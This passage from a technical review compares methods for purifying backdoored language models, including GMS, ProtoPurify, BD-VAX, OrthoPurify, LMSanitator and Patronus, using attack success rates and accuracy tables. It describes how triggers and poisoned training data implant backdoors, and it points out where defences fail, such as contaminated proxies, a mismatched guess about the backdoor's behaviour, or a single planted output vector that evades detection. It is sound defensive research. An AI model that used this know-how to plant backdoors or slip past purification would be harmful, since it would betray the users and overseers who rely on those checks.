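| Llama-2-7B | 98.7% | 12.2% | 14.9% | 91.5% | 96.7% |
| Mistral-7B | 98.9% | 3.8% | 7.7% | 91.9% | 97.1% |
| Qwen-2.5-7B | 98.5% | 16.4% | 15.1% | 91.7% | 97.0% |

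After GMS, the LWS attack works about as well as it does on a clean model, so little sign of the backdoor remains. But GMS also lowers accuracy by four to five points, so the model gives 1.7 to 2.8 times as many wrong answers as a clean model. For the three larger models, Tong and colleagues trained and swapped only LoRA modules, so those tests don't cover a backdoor in the base weights.

GMS is most useful when the available clean proxy is related to the task but not good at it. On SST-2, a defender could reasonably use the IMDB proxy alone. It had an accuracy of 89.1% and an ASR of 10.8% on LWS, so GMS gained less than three points over it. On AG News, the proxy, trained on BBC news stories, scored only 70.2%, while GMS reached 90% to 93%.

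Both of its known failures follow from the score. If the proxy has the same backdoor with the same trigger, no combination lowers the attack success rate. The first term of the score is then always zero, so the search only maximises accuracy, which reached 95.8% in Tong and colleagues' test.

The other failure came on AG News, when at least 80% of the "clean" set was poisoned. Poisoned examples carry the attacker's labels, so a model that loses its backdoor gets them "wrong" and seems less accurate. Let p be the share of poison in the "clean" set and q the share of harmless examples in the suspected set. Removing the backdoor improves the score only if

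(1 − α)(1 − q) > αp.

With α = 0.4 and q = 0.5, this means 0.3 > 0.4p, so p must be below 75%. The AG News result fits that limit, since GMS still worked at 70%. The limit is higher with a purer suspected set, which may be why GMS worked with 90% poison on SST-2. Few real datasets contain close to that much poison.

### How these methods meet the four requirements

Most of the repair work can't be reused on other models, because activation ranges, pruning scores and the choice of which matrices to swap depend on the suspect model's weights. The partner models are more reusable, since a proxy or one of Lethe's clean models can help purify other models with the same architecture and task.

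Knowing about the attack helps with several of these methods. A defender who suspects a sentence-structure trigger could choose gradient-based head pruning, and one who can identify the poisoned examples can give GMS better data. With perfect clean and poisoned sets, GMS kept 95.6% accuracy against BadNet on SST-2, compared with 93.6% when it guessed those sets as usual. Knowing the task is closer to necessary, because PURE and all the merging methods need data or models from the same task or a similar one.

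Pruning and GMS are somewhat interpretable because they produce a list of the parts they removed. But the HumanEval results show that a part on such a list may have mattered more for programming than for the backdoor. Averaging changes every weight, so it doesn't show where the backdoor was.

*Plato's Form* gives Wanda, averaging and GMS the higher grade for runtime efficiency because they need no gradient training. GMS must test many candidate models, but this took only four minutes for RoBERTa-large on one GPU. Fine-pruning and PURE train every model they repair. Lethe trains a clean partner model and also adds definitions to every later prompt, making it longer.

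## Can weights be edited to remove a backdoor whose trigger is unknown?

Merging can remove a backdoor when the trigger is unknown, but the defender needs a partner model for the same kind of task, or the data to train one. Weight editing changes only the suspect model's own weights. The defender finds the part of the weights that carries the backdoor, then weakens or deletes it. Knowing the trigger makes this easier. NEEDLE, the method of Kim and colleagues, compares the model's activations with and without the trigger, then edits the weights so they no longer produce that difference. A defender who doesn't know the trigger needs another way to tell the backdoor from what the model learned legitimately.

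Chen and colleagues designed ProtoPurify to remove backdoors whose triggers are unknown. They planted their own backdoors in a public base model, using several attacks, and recorded how each one changed the weights. The changes were correlated, even between different attacks. If backdoors in general leave a similar trace in the weights, a defender can learn that trace by planting backdoors and then look for it in a submitted model.

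The method also relies on a 2022 finding by Ilharco and colleagues that the weight change from fine-tuning behaves roughly like an ordinary vector. Adding it to a model adds a skill, and subtracting it suppresses that skill. ProtoPurify treats a backdoor as a skill that can be suppressed the same way.

### The four stages of ProtoPurify

In the first stage, the defender fine-tunes the base model twice with identical settings, once on a clean dataset and once on the same dataset with poisoned examples added. The difference between the two results is a backdoor vector:

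v = θ(backdoored) − θ(clean),

where θ lists all the weights that training can change. Both models learned the same task, so most of that learning cancels out and v contains mainly the backdoor. The cancellation isn't exact, if only because the backdoored model trained on more examples. The defender repeats this with other datasets and attacks. Chen and colleagues also varied the number and position of the trigger words, for instance by putting one word at the start of the input or splitting two between the instruction and the input.

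The second stage averages the n backdoor vectors from each dataset into a prototype:

p = (v₁ + v₂ + … + vₙ) ÷ n.

Averaging keeps what the vectors share and shrinks what is peculiar to one of them. When a suspect model arrives, the defender computes its total change from the base model,

w = θ(suspect) − θ(base),

and picks the prototype with the highest cosine similarity to w. This is a noisy comparison, because w also includes everything the model learned about its proper task. The defender has no clean twin of the suspect model to subtract.

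The third stage chooses a boundary layer, below which ProtoPurify leaves the weights alone. The lower layers deal mostly with words and grammar, and changing them can make the model incoherent. For each layer l, the defender computes

s(l) = |cos(w(l), p(l))|,

using only that layer's part of w and p. These scores were fairly stable in the lowest layers and then rose sharply. If μ and σ are the mean and standard deviation of the scores in the lowest layers, the boundary is the first layer that meets both of these conditions:

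s(l) ≥ μ + κσ and s(l) − s(l−1) ≥ εσ.

The defender sets κ and ε in advance. On Llama3-8B, the rule placed the boundary at layer 4 for the Emotion dataset and layer 6 for SST-2. The model has 32 layers, so the edit still reaches most of them, and the boundary does more to protect a few layers than to locate the backdoor. When Chen and colleagues moved the boundary deeper, clean accuracy rose but more of the backdoor survived.

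The fourth stage edits the weight matrices from the boundary upwards. For each one, the defender takes the change from the base model, ΔW, and splits it by singular value decomposition:

ΔW = λ₁a₁b₁ᵀ + λ₂a₂b₂ᵀ + … + λᵣaᵣbᵣᵀ.

Each component responds to one direction in the incoming activation, bᵢ, and adds to the output in one direction, aᵢ. The singular value λᵢ gives its strength. A matrix fine-tuned with LoRA at r = 8 has at most eight such components. The defender then measures how strongly each component matches ΔP, the prototype's values for the same matrix:

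cᵢ = |⟨ΔP, aᵢbᵢᵀ⟩|.

The angle brackets mean multiplying the two matrices entry by entry and adding up the products. Chen and colleagues call cᵢ the backdoor signal. Components with a signal above the threshold

τ = mean of the signals + η × their standard deviation

have their singular values reduced to

λᵢ* = λᵢ(1 − α),

where α is the purification strength. Finally, the defender rebuilds the matrix by adding all the components, reduced or not, to the base weights.

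For example, if a matrix has three components with signals 0.2, 0.3 and 1.6, their mean is 0.7 and their standard deviation is 0.64, so with η = 1 the threshold is 1.34. Only the third signal exceeds it. If the third component's singular value is 5 and α is 0.9, the new value is 5 × (1 − 0.9) = 0.5. The first two components are unchanged.

Setting α to 1 would remove the third component, while setting it to 1.2 would change the component's singular value to −1 and reverse its contribution to the output. When Chen and colleagues tried values above 1, clean accuracy quickly collapsed. They recommend an α between 0.9 and 1, which a defender can use as a default without knowing the trigger.

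### ProtoPurify's results on classification

Chen and colleagues tested ProtoPurify against four attacks on five classification datasets. For each dataset, they left out any backdoor vectors made from it. Over these 20 combinations, the attack success rate (ASR) after purification averaged about 10% on Llama3-8B and 14% on Mistral-7B, while clean accuracy fell by an average of 1.5 and 2.5 points, respectively. CROW did much worse on both measures in the same tests. The table shows some of the best and worst results.

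| Dataset and attack | Model | ASR | Clean accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| MNLI, BadNet | Llama3-8B | 100% → 1.6% | 86.6% → 83.1% |
| SST-2, composite attack | Llama3-8B | 100% → 4.4% | 95.7% → 91.3% |
| Emotion, virtual prompt injection | Llama3-8B | 98.8% → 11.7% | 94.9% → 86.1% |
| QQP, BadNet | Llama3-8B | 100% → 17.7% | 85.3% → 81.2% |
| QQP, virtual prompt injection | Mistral-7B | 100% → 20.0% | 92.2% → 88.9% |
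| MNLI, virtual prompt injection | Mistral-7B | 100% → 33.1% | 38.0% → 46.2% |

These are good results for a method that uses no data from the model's task, but they are weaker than those in the paper's abstract. According to the abstract, ProtoPurify reduces the ASR to below 10% and clean performance by less than 3%. The ASR was below 10% in only 16 of the 40 combinations of dataset, attack and model, and the accuracy loss was below 3 points in only 20. The largest loss was 9.6 points, for BadEdit on SST-2 with Mistral-7B.

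The average accuracy loss on Llama3-8B also understates the typical loss, because it includes two models that BadEdit had badly damaged and purification partly repaired. Accuracy rose from 44.6% to 64.3% on MNLI and from 60.0% to 69.4% on QQP. Without these two cases, the average loss is a little over 3 points.

The highest ASR in the table, 33.1%, may be weak evidence that the backdoor survived. MNLI has three classes, and the backdoored model was right on only 38% of clean inputs, little better than guessing. If the attacker's output was one of the three labels, a guessing model would give it about a third of the time even without a backdoor. The two QQP results are clearer evidence that some of the backdoor can survive, because those models worked well before purification.

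ProtoPurify didn't beat every other defence in every test. Against BadNet on QQP with Llama3-8B, BEEAR left a lower attack success rate (13.7%) and a higher clean accuracy (87.1%). But BEEAR requires some knowledge of the attacker's intended output, and ProtoPurify doesn't.

It is unclear how much clean accuracy purification loses on SST-2, because the paper gives two sets of figures. In the main results, Llama3-8B's clean accuracy after purification is 91.3% to 93.8%, depending on the attack. A later table, which compares ways of building the backdoor vector, has identical ASRs but lists accuracy as 85.9% to 90.5%. A second run is unlikely to explain the difference, because the models chose their outputs partly at random and the ASRs would have changed too. The average loss is 3.1 points in the first set and 7.3 in the second.

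The same two tables give different accuracies for virtual prompt injection on Emotion, 86.1% and 46.1%. A misprint seems likely, because the average that Chen and colleagues give in the text fits only the higher figure. For SST-2, however, the average in the text fits the lower set of figures, so the main results can't simply be assumed correct.

The test backdoors may have been only partly unknown. Chen and colleagues describe holding back the dataset under test, but not the attack. The backdoors they made themselves came from the same four attacks as the ones ProtoPurify had to remove. A new kind of attack might leave a less familiar trace. Their tests on text generation are more reassuring on this point because they include two attacks from outside the four.

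### Why subtraction and averaging matter

Chen and colleagues also built prototypes from the backdoored model's whole change from the base, without subtracting the clean model. On Emotion, clean accuracy fell to between 0% and 24%, and two of the four ASRs were 0% only because the models no longer worked. On SST-2, accuracy averaged 81%, but the ASR was still 58%. Such a prototype contains ordinary task learning as well as the backdoor, so the edit removes some of both.

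They also compared the average with principal component analysis, which instead summarises the vectors by the direction in which they differ most.

| How the prototype was made | Emotion: ASR | Emotion: clean accuracy | SST-2: ASR | SST-2: clean accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Average | 9.7% | 78.1% | 9.8% | 88.4% |
| First principal component | 17.0% | 71.4% | 17.2% | 77.8% |

A small example shows why the average works better than principal component analysis. Suppose one home-made backdoor changes two weights by (5, 1) and another changes them by (5, −1). Their average, (5, 0), is the change they share. Principal component analysis first subtracts this average, leaving (0, 1) and (0, −1), and then returns the direction (0, 1), so it discards the shared change that the defender wants.

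### What ProtoPurify does to a clean model

ProtoPurify also lowered the accuracy of clean models, by 1.6 points on Emotion and 2.6 on SST-2. Chen and colleagues say these losses are small because a clean model's weights match the prototype only weakly.

But ProtoPurify edits a matrix even when the match is weak, because it compares each signal only with the others in the same matrix. If the three signals in the worked example were all 100 times smaller, the third would still exceed the threshold, and its component would still lose 90% of its strength. Setting a minimum signal below which the method leaves a matrix alone might prevent some of these edits in clean models.

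The loss of 2.6 points on SST-2 is close to the 3.1 points that backdoored models lost in the main results. The edit itself therefore seems to cause much of the loss, whether or not the model has a backdoor.

### BD-VAX plants new backdoors in the suspect model

ProtoPurify requires the base model. Li and Kim (2026), in *Purifying Generative LLMs from Backdoors without Prior Knowledge or Clean Reference*, avoid this requirement by planting backdoors of their own in the suspect model itself. They call their method BD-VAX and compare the process to vaccination.

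Li and Kim first investigated which weights a backdoor depends on. Each layer of a language model has an attention part and an MLP (multilayer perceptron), which processes each token separately. They backdoored Llama-2-7B-Chat and then undid the weight changes in one part or the other. Only undoing the MLP changes removed the backdoor, and they had to do so in at least 12 consecutive layers. The backdoor even survived when they shuffled the changes among layers. The model evidently held many copies of the link between trigger and response, which would help explain why deleting a few neurons so often fails.

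BD-VAX therefore looks for suspicious channels across all the MLPs. A channel is a neuron together with its incoming and outgoing weights. The method has four steps:

1. The defender fine-tunes one copy of the suspect model on 500 clean examples from Alpaca, and another copy on the same examples plus poisoned versions of them. The poisoned versions contain an invented trigger and response, such as "PurpleWolf" and "You are garbage!".
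2. The defender subtracts the first copy's weights from the second's. Both copies contain the original backdoor, so it largely cancels out, and the difference shows where the new one went. The defender does this six times with different examples, triggers and responses.
3. Each channel gets the score

   score = average size of its change + λ × average agreement.

The agreement between a channel's changes in two of the six differences is their cosine, or zero if the cosine is negative. Li and Kim set λ to 0.01. The defender then resets the highest-scoring channels to random values and fine-tunes the model on about 200 clean examples to repair the damage.

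Suppose one channel changes by 0.020 on average with an agreement of 0.9, and another changes by 0.025 with an agreement of 0.1. Their scores are 0.020 + 0.009 = 0.029 and 0.025 + 0.001 = 0.026, so the first ranks higher even though it changes less.

The procedure relies on the assumption that a new backdoor forms in the same channels as the old one, since no step measures the old backdoor directly.

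### How well BD-VAX works

Li and Kim tested the method on insult and refusal backdoors, using five attacks to plant each type. The table shows the results when the defender can edit the whole model.

| Model | Behaviour | ASR before, range | Mean ASR after CROW | Mean ASR after BD-VAX |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-2-7B | Insults | 4–60% | 8.7% | 2.1% |
| Llama-2-7B | Refusals | 63–99% | 51.4% | 6.7% |
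| Llama-2-13B | Insults | 3–95% | 24.5% | 3.2% |
| Llama-2-13B | Refusals | 75–100% | 68.4% | 26.5% |
| Mistral-7B | Insults | 8–100% | 40.3% | 3.6% |

The refusal results are more informative than the insult results, because several of the insult attacks hardly worked even before purification, which makes their averages afterward look better. On two CodeLlama models, BD-VAX also cut the attack success rate of a code backdoor from 67% to 2% and from 76% to 3%.

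BD-VAX did little lasting harm to the smaller Llama model. After an insult attack, the model's MT-Bench score was 3.5, compared with 6.3 for a clean model, and BD-VAX raised it to 5.7. Fine-tuning alone raised it to 5.8, so the fine-tuning step at the end of BD-VAX probably accounts for most of the recovery.

CROW's poor results are partly due to the training settings. CROW originally trained LoRA adapters at a learning rate of 0.001, which Li and Kim point out is five to ten times the usual rate. At the usual rates, it was much less effective at removing backdoors. When they raised the rate to 0.001 for plain fine-tuning, that also lowered the ASR considerably. Some of the success Min and colleagues reported for CROW may therefore come from heavy training rather than from its penalty on jumps between layers.

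The title of Li and Kim's paper describes purification without prior knowledge, which is true of the trigger but less so of the behaviour. In the results above, the home-made backdoors were of the same kind as the one to be removed. Li and Kim also used BadNet insult backdoors to identify channels, then tried those channels against other backdoors. This left ASRs of 0% to 5% for the four other insult attacks. For a refusal backdoor, the ASR stayed at 84%, compared with 7.5% when the home-made backdoors also caused refusals. A defender who guesses the wrong behaviour could therefore leave the backdoor almost intact.

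Resetting more channels to cover several behaviours would weaken the model on other tasks. When Li and Kim raised the share of reset channels in Llama-2-7B from 1% to 5%, the ASR of an insult backdoor fell from 6% to 3%, but the score on school mathematics also fell, from 19.6% to 9.2%. The best share also varies by model, and they used 3% for this one but 8% for the larger one. On Mistral, they had to reset some attention heads too. A defender who doesn't know the trigger would struggle to find such settings for a new architecture.

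Another test of BD-VAX casts some doubt on the idea that backdoors share a signature. Against a refusal backdoor, scoring channels only by the size of their change left an attack success rate of 10.3%, about the same as the full score. Scoring them only by whether different backdoors changed them in the same direction left 77%. Including this agreement term slightly improved performance on ordinary benchmarks, from 58.9% to 59.4%, but did not measurably improve removal. BD-VAX may work mainly because backdoor training changes some channels a lot, and less because different backdoors change them in the same direction.

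Kim and colleagues got much weaker results from BD-VAX on newer models. The mean ASR over six backdoors was 38% on Gemma-3-4B and 28% on Qwen3-4B, with large differences between backdoors. On Qwen, the two code backdoors still worked 74% and 33% of the time. BD-VAX still did far better than plain fine-tuning, and its results were close to those of fine-tuning on prompts that contained the real trigger, which left an ASR of about 30% on both models. NEEDLE left an ASR of only 1.7% on Gemma and 5% on Qwen, but it also needs the trigger.

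BD-VAX did not reduce the models' benchmark scores in these tests, but it changed their output more than any other defence. The KL divergence was about 0.7 nats per token on both models, at least six times NEEDLE's. Harmful responses rose by an average of 6.5 points on Gemma and 1.4 on Qwen.

*Backdoor Collapse* describes Locphylax, another method that plants known backdoors in a compromised model. It relies on the observation that the planted backdoors and the unknown one cluster together in the model's internal representations. Locphylax then trains the model to give normal answers again, which should disable the unknown backdoor along with the planted ones. The paper reports an average ASR of 4.41%. Like BD-VAX, the method depends on the unknown backdoor being similar enough to the planted ones.

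### OrthoPurify compares the suspect model with normal training

A defender can also learn what normal fine-tuning looks like and remove whatever deviates from it. *Purifying Backdoored Large Vision-Language Models by Removing Hijacked Directions* does this for models that answer questions about images. These models have an adapter that converts image features into a form the language model can use, and the main experiments assume the attacker fine-tuned only this adapter.

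The paper compares the five strongest directions in a backdoored adapter's weight change with those in a clean one's. For all six attacks, most directions were within 30° of the clean ones, but one was more than 70° away. The backdoor had diverted a direction that clean training would have used for the task, which the paper calls hijacking, without making the weight change noticeably larger. Removing the diverted direction reduced the attack success rate to about 0%. Keeping only that direction also gave a low rate, so the backdoor depended on ordinary task learning too.

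A defender has no clean version of the adapter for this comparison, so OrthoPurify, the paper's method, makes a rough substitute by fine-tuning the original public weights on a few clean examples for 2 to 16 steps. This is far too few to finish the training, but the main directions emerge almost at once. After two steps with eight examples each, using the substitute identified nearly the same hijacked directions as using a fully trained clean model, with a cosine similarity above 0.97.

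OrthoPurify treats every direction more than 50° from the clean ones as hijacked and removes it:

W(purified) = W(suspect) − ΔW D Dᵀ,

where ΔW is the suspect adapter's change from the public weights and the columns of D are the hijacked directions. If there is only one such direction, d, with length 1, the part of the change that remains responds to it with

ΔW d − ΔW d(dᵀd) = 0.

The matrix then maps inputs along direction d exactly as the public model did. Fine-tuning on clean data tends to miss such directions. In the paper's tests, OrthoPurify left at most 17% of the weight change along the hijacked directions, while the other defences left at least 93%. The paper reports attack success rates near zero on LLaVA-1.5 and Qwen3-VL.

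OrthoPurify doesn't need backdoors to resemble one another, which is an advantage over ProtoPurify and BD-VAX when the attack is new. But it needs the public weights and clean examples from the model's own task, which a service often lacks. If the service used examples from another task, what the model legitimately learned might look like a backdoor, and OrthoPurify would remove that instead.

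## Can defensive work on one model be reused on the next?

BD-VAX and OrthoPurify start from scratch with every model. ProtoPurify does most of its work in advance, and a service would reuse the results for many customers. How well this works depends on what each new model has in common with the models used to prepare the defence.

### What a defender can keep

ProtoPurify's pool of backdoor vectors, W2SDefense's clean teacher and GMS's proxy model could all be reused. Two other methods deal with backdoors that an attacker plants in a pretrained model before anyone adapts it to a task. *LMSanitator* (Wei, Meng and colleagues) recovers a signature of the attack from the model, and *Patronus* (Zhao, Zhao and colleagues, 2025) purifies the pretrained model itself.

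| What the defender keeps | Method | What the next case must share with the first |
|---|---|---|
| Pool of backdoor vectors | ProtoPurify | The base model |
| Clean teacher | W2SDefense | The task |
| Proxy model | GMS | The architecture and a similar task |
| Attack signature | LMSanitator | The same pretrained model, with its weights frozen |
| Purified pretrained model | Patronus | The same pretrained model, which users may fine-tune |

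The first three can be reused on other suspect models. The last two are specific to one pretrained model but are reusable across the many tasks people build on it. *Plato's Form* uses a single grade for reusability, which doesn't distinguish between these two kinds of reuse.

A good test of reuse changes one factor at a time, such as the dataset, the kind of task, the attack or the base model. The defender prepares the defence without that factor, applies it to a model that has it, and compares the result with a defence prepared for that very case:

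price of reuse = ASR with the reused defence − ASR with the purpose-built one.

If the reused defence leaves an attack success rate (ASR) of 12% and the purpose-built one leaves 4%, reuse raises the ASR by 8 percentage points. The loss in clean accuracy is the purpose-built defence's accuracy minus the reused one's. Without results for the purpose-built defence, a tester can tell that reuse works but not how much worse it performs.

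### ProtoPurify on new datasets and on free text

Chen and colleagues left the evaluation dataset out of the pool in their main tests. They also measured the effect of this, using stand-ins for the Emotion and SST-2 datasets. Leaving out vectors from related tasks raised the attack success rate by 8.0 and 3.4 points and lowered clean accuracy by 4.0 and 3.3 points. ProtoPurify therefore works on unfamiliar datasets, though less well than on familiar ones.

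In a more demanding test, Chen and colleagues used prototypes built only from classification tasks to purify models that write free text. They ran it on CHAT-BACKDOOR, a collection of 24,000 conversations, with three attacks. DTBA spreads its trigger over several turns, AutoPoison corrupts instruction-tuning examples, and virtual prompt injection (VPI) is triggered by a topic.

| Attack | Model | ASR | Clean accuracy |
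|---|---|---|---|
| DTBA | Llama3-8B | 59.5% → 8.5% | 81.0% → 80.5% |
| DTBA | Mistral-7B | 77.0% → 6.0% | 55.0% → 87.5% |
| AutoPoison | Llama3-8B | 80.0% → 6.5% | 99.9% → 95.5% |
| AutoPoison | Mistral-7B | 82.7% → 8.0% | 99.9% → 96.0% |
| VPI | Llama3-8B | 99.0% → 8.0% | 97.5% → 94.5% |
| VPI | Mistral-7B | 100% → 9.0% | 99.0% → 95.0% |

The best evidence that ProtoPurify's prototypes generalize comes from DTBA and AutoPoison, where the attack success rate (ASR) fell below 10% even though both the kind of task and the attack were new.

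Oddly, the prototypes did better here than on the classification tasks they came from. Across the five classification datasets, VPI's average attack success rate after purification was 13% on Llama3-8B and 22% on Mistral-7B. This may be because a classifier can give the attacker's label by mistake, whereas a chat model would seldom produce the attacker's text by accident. The attack success rate on clean models would settle this, but the paper doesn't report it.

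Chen and colleagues did not build prototypes from text-generation backdoors for comparison, so the loss in effectiveness from moving to free text is also unknown. The accuracy figures are hard to interpret too, because the paper's formula for clean accuracy compares each output with a correct label, which an open-ended conversation doesn't have.

The classification results provide no evidence about new attacks, because the pool and the test models came from the same four attacks. A simple test would be to remove every BadEdit vector from the pool and then purify a BadEdit model. BadEdit would be a good choice because it is the only one of the four that doesn't work through training.

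### Moving to another base model

In practice, a ProtoPurify pool can be reused only across models that share a base model, although Chen and colleagues say that it can serve models with the same architecture. ProtoPurify compares a suspect model's weight changes with the prototype entry by entry, which makes sense only if each entry plays the same role in both. Separate pre-training runs give neurons different roles, even when the models' matrices have the same shape. A service that accepts ten base models would therefore need ten pools, each with the roughly 50 backdoor vectors per dataset that Chen and colleagues recommend.

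Oozeer and colleagues (2025), in *Activation Space Interventions Can Be Transferred Between Large Language Models*, try to reuse defensive work across models through activations instead of weights. They train a mapping from one model's activations to another's and use it to transfer steering vectors, which change a model's behaviour when added to its activations. They tested this on backdoor removal, among other tasks. However, each pair of models needs its own mapping, and steering changes only the activations at runtime, so the backdoor stays in the weights.

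### Reusing GMS's choice of modules

GMS searches for the weight matrices in a suspect model to replace with those of a proxy. The best choice depends on the suspect model, but Tong and colleagues found that it also works fairly well on other models. For each of four datasets, they applied the replacements found for a BadNet model to models with three other backdoors: learnable word substitution (LWS), HiddenKiller and InsertSent, which uses a whole sentence as its trigger.

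Using the borrowed list instead of a fresh search raised the average ASR across these 12 cases from 19.6% to 24.4% and lowered clean accuracy by only 0.4 points. The table shows the five largest increases in ASR.

| Dataset and attack | Fresh search | Borrowed list | Clean model |
|---|---|---|---|
| MNLI, LWS | 14.0% | 27.0% | 26.4% |
| SST-2, LWS | 9.7% | 22.3% | 12.8% |
| OLID, InsertSent | 28.0% | 37.4% | 31.0% |
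| SST-2, InsertSent | 1.9% | 9.8% | 2.2% |
| AG News, HiddenKiller | 6.5% | 12.0% | 1.1% |

With the borrowed list, the LWS attack succeeded on MNLI about as often as it does on a clean model, so the larger increase there is harmless. On SST-2 and AG News, some of the backdoor probably remained.

A new search for replacements needs examples from the suspect model's training data, but reusing an existing list doesn't. A defender could plant a BadNet backdoor in their own model, search for the best replacements, and apply the resulting list to a downloaded model whose training data they haven't seen. The defender would still need a proxy and would have to know the task, because Tong and colleagues used a separate list for each dataset. They did not test a list on another dataset or architecture.

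The proxy is easier to reuse. Tong and colleagues purified SST-2 models with proxies trained on IMDB film reviews, Yelp reviews or Amazon reviews. Clean accuracy stayed above 92% with all three, but the attack success rate of LWS ranged from 12.6% with the IMDB proxy to 23.2% with the Yelp one. A service could probably keep one proxy for sentiment models of a given architecture, but a well-matched proxy would remove some backdoors better.

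### LMSanitator: checking a pretrained model once

An attacker who poisons a pretrained model doesn't know which tasks people will use it for, so the attacker chooses an output vector rather than a label and trains the model to produce that vector whenever the trigger appears. A classifier built on top then assigns the vector to one of its labels. Attackers usually plant several vectors, each with its own trigger, to improve the odds that one leads to the label they want.

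Wei and colleagues designed LMSanitator for prompt-tuning, in which users keep the pretrained weights frozen and train only a small set of extra vectors for each task. The attacker's output vectors then stay almost the same from task to task, so a defender can look for them once:

1. The defender inserts a few trainable vectors into ordinary sentences and adjusts them until the model's output is far from normal and nearly the same for every sentence. Real triggers have both effects. An extra term in the loss steers later searches away from outputs already found.
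2. The defender discards results that depend on inserted vectors outside the range of real word vectors, and results for which the outputs still vary too much between sentences.
3. While the model is in use, LMSanitator compares the plus and minus signs of each output with those of the recovered vectors. If more than 80% match, it removes words from the input until the match disappears.

BERT-base's output has 768 numbers, so an input counts as triggered if at least 615 signs match. Two unrelated outputs with random signs would match in about 384 places.

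In a test on 960 models, half clean and half backdoored, LMSanitator classified 92.8% correctly. It wrongly flagged 29 clean models and missed 40 backdoored ones, 27 of which were RoBERTa-large models. In a separate test, it found 239 of the 252 vectors that Wei and colleagues had planted in 42 models.

The recovered vectors then protected classifiers for six tasks. Across 72 combinations of task, model and attack, the ASR fell below 5% in 50 and below 1% in 40. These results somewhat overstate the defense's effectiveness, because Wei and colleagues first added any planted vectors that the search had missed. A real defender couldn't do this, and a missed vector would leave every task built on that model exposed.

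LMSanitator leaves the model's weights unchanged, so it doesn't purify the model. Zhao and colleagues also object that fine-tuning shifts a model's outputs, so signatures recovered beforehand no longer match. The objection doesn't apply to prompt-tuning, which keeps the pretrained weights frozen, but it does limit LMSanitator to users who prompt-tune.

### Patronus: purifying the pretrained model

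Patronus searches for the trigger words themselves, which stay the same however much the weights change. The defender can then repair the pretrained model once, before anyone fine-tunes it, by minimising

loss = distance between outputs with and without the trigger + λ × distance between new and old outputs without the trigger.

The first term trains the model to ignore the recovered triggers. The second keeps its ordinary outputs close to those of a frozen copy, and λ sets the balance between the two.

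Zhao and colleagues also tried repairing the model separately for each task by adding the recovered triggers to that task's training examples while keeping the correct labels. Comparing the two approaches shows how much protection is lost through reuse. The table shows the average ASR over nine tasks for BERT models backdoored with two attacks, NeuBA and POR-2, which both tie triggers to chosen output vectors.

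| Attack | No defence | Pretrained model repaired once | Repaired for each task | Clean model |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| NeuBA | 45.2% | 14.1% | 10.7% | 11.5% |
| POR-2 | 91.0% | 13.4% | 11.0% | 11.5% |

Repairing the model once, rather than for each task, leaves the attack success rate 2 to 3 points higher on average, a small increase given the repeated work it avoids. But on OLID, the dataset of offensive tweets, POR-2 still succeeded 45.6% of the time after the single repair, compared with 31.1% after the task-specific one. Zhao and colleagues also tested a third attack, but its row for the single repair repeats the same accuracy figures for different tasks and looks like a misprint.

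The repair depends on finding the triggers. Patronus found at least 98.9% of single-token triggers, but only 77% to 86% of whole-word triggers. Zhao and colleagues argue that removing most triggers also disables the rest, because they all lead to the same region of the output space. This is hard to reconcile with their observation that different triggers produce clearly separated outputs, a separation the search relies on.

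The experiments mainly tested word triggers in BERT and similar models, plus the small language model GPT-Neo. For writing-style triggers, Zhao and colleagues suggest checking the inputs instead.

### The security risk of sharing a defence

A prototype reused for every customer is a fixed target for attackers. It could leak even if nobody steals it, because customers can compare the purified weights they get back with the weights they submitted.

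Chen and colleagues tested an attacker who knows about the defence and strengthens the backdoor in advance. When the attacker also had access to the prototype, the average attack success rate after purification was 7.8% on Emotion and 8.0% on SST-2, compared with 8.6% and 11.1% when the prototype was secret. The rates for ordinary backdoors in the main tests were 9.7% and 9.8%, so knowing about the defence gave the attacker no clear advantage, with or without the prototype.

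This is partly because the attackers weakened their own backdoor. On the Emotion dataset, trying to strengthen the backdoor without access to the prototype lowered the average attack success rate from 95.2% to 73.5% before any purification, and more forceful versions ruined the model. Chen and colleagues tested only this one kind of adaptation.

Zhao and colleagues tested three adapted attacks, each aimed at one of the patterns that Patronus looks for. Only one produced a strong backdoor, and Patronus reduced its attack success rate to about 8% or less on all four tasks tested. LMSanitator was more vulnerable to a simple change. When Wei and colleagues planted one output vector instead of several, LMSanitator detected only 77% to 80% of the backdoored RoBERTa-large models, though it still detected every backdoored BERT model.

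A shared defence can also fail even if no attacker has studied it. GMS leaves a backdoor fully working if the proxy contains the same one, so a service that used one contaminated proxy for all its sentiment models would not remove that backdoor from any of them. Training the proxy on data of known origin would reduce this risk, but it would add back some of the work that reuse was meant to save.

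## How much does partial knowledge of the backdoor help?

A defender sometimes has a clue about the backdoor. They may suspect a certain attack, know what the model is for, or even have the trigger. If a method is customizable, the clue should lead to a better result. A tester can measure this by running the method with and without the clue while keeping everything else the same:

gain in removal = ASR without the clue − ASR with the clue,

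gain in accuracy = clean accuracy with the clue − clean accuracy without it.

Both numbers matter, since a badly damaged model can also have a low attack success rate (ASR).

### Clues are different from settings

Many methods have a setting that balances backdoor removal against accuracy. In ProtoPurify, this is the purification strength, which Chen and colleagues recommend setting between 0.9 and 1. In GMS, it is the weight α, which defaults to 0.4. Tong and colleagues suggest values around 0.1 for defenders who care most about removal and up to 1.0 for those who care most about accuracy.

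A defender can change these settings without knowing anything about the attack, usually improving one number at the expense of the other. This is useful, but it isn't customizability, because a real clue about the attack should improve at least one number without making the other worse.

A clue can also help a defender choose a setting. For example, Tong and colleagues recommend a more aggressive α against HiddenKiller on tweets. Knowing the trigger helps most, because the defender can then measure the attack success rate at each setting.

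### Knowing the likely attack

A defender who suspects a certain attack can build ProtoPurify's prototype from only the backdoor vectors that resemble that attack. Chen and colleagues compared ten vectors matched to the attack with ten chosen at random. The last column below adds their main results, where the defender had no information about the attack but used the recommended pool of about 50 vectors per dataset. Each cell gives the ASR, then clean accuracy.

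| Dataset and attack | 10 random vectors | 10 matched vectors | About 50 mixed vectors |
|---|---|---|---|
| Emotion, composite attack | 37.2%, 83.3% | 6.7%, 88.9% | 6.3%, 90.2% |
| Emotion, BadEdit | 24.7%, 41.1% | 11.6%, 49.8% | 10.1%, 51.2% |
| SST-2, composite attack | 23.8%, 79.6% | 5.3%, 85.7% | 4.4%, 91.3% |
| SST-2, BadEdit | 31.9%, 71.4% | 8.2%, 78.7% | 9.3%, 92.5% |

With ten vectors, the clue lowered the ASR by 21 points on average and raised accuracy by 7. Both improved in all four cases.

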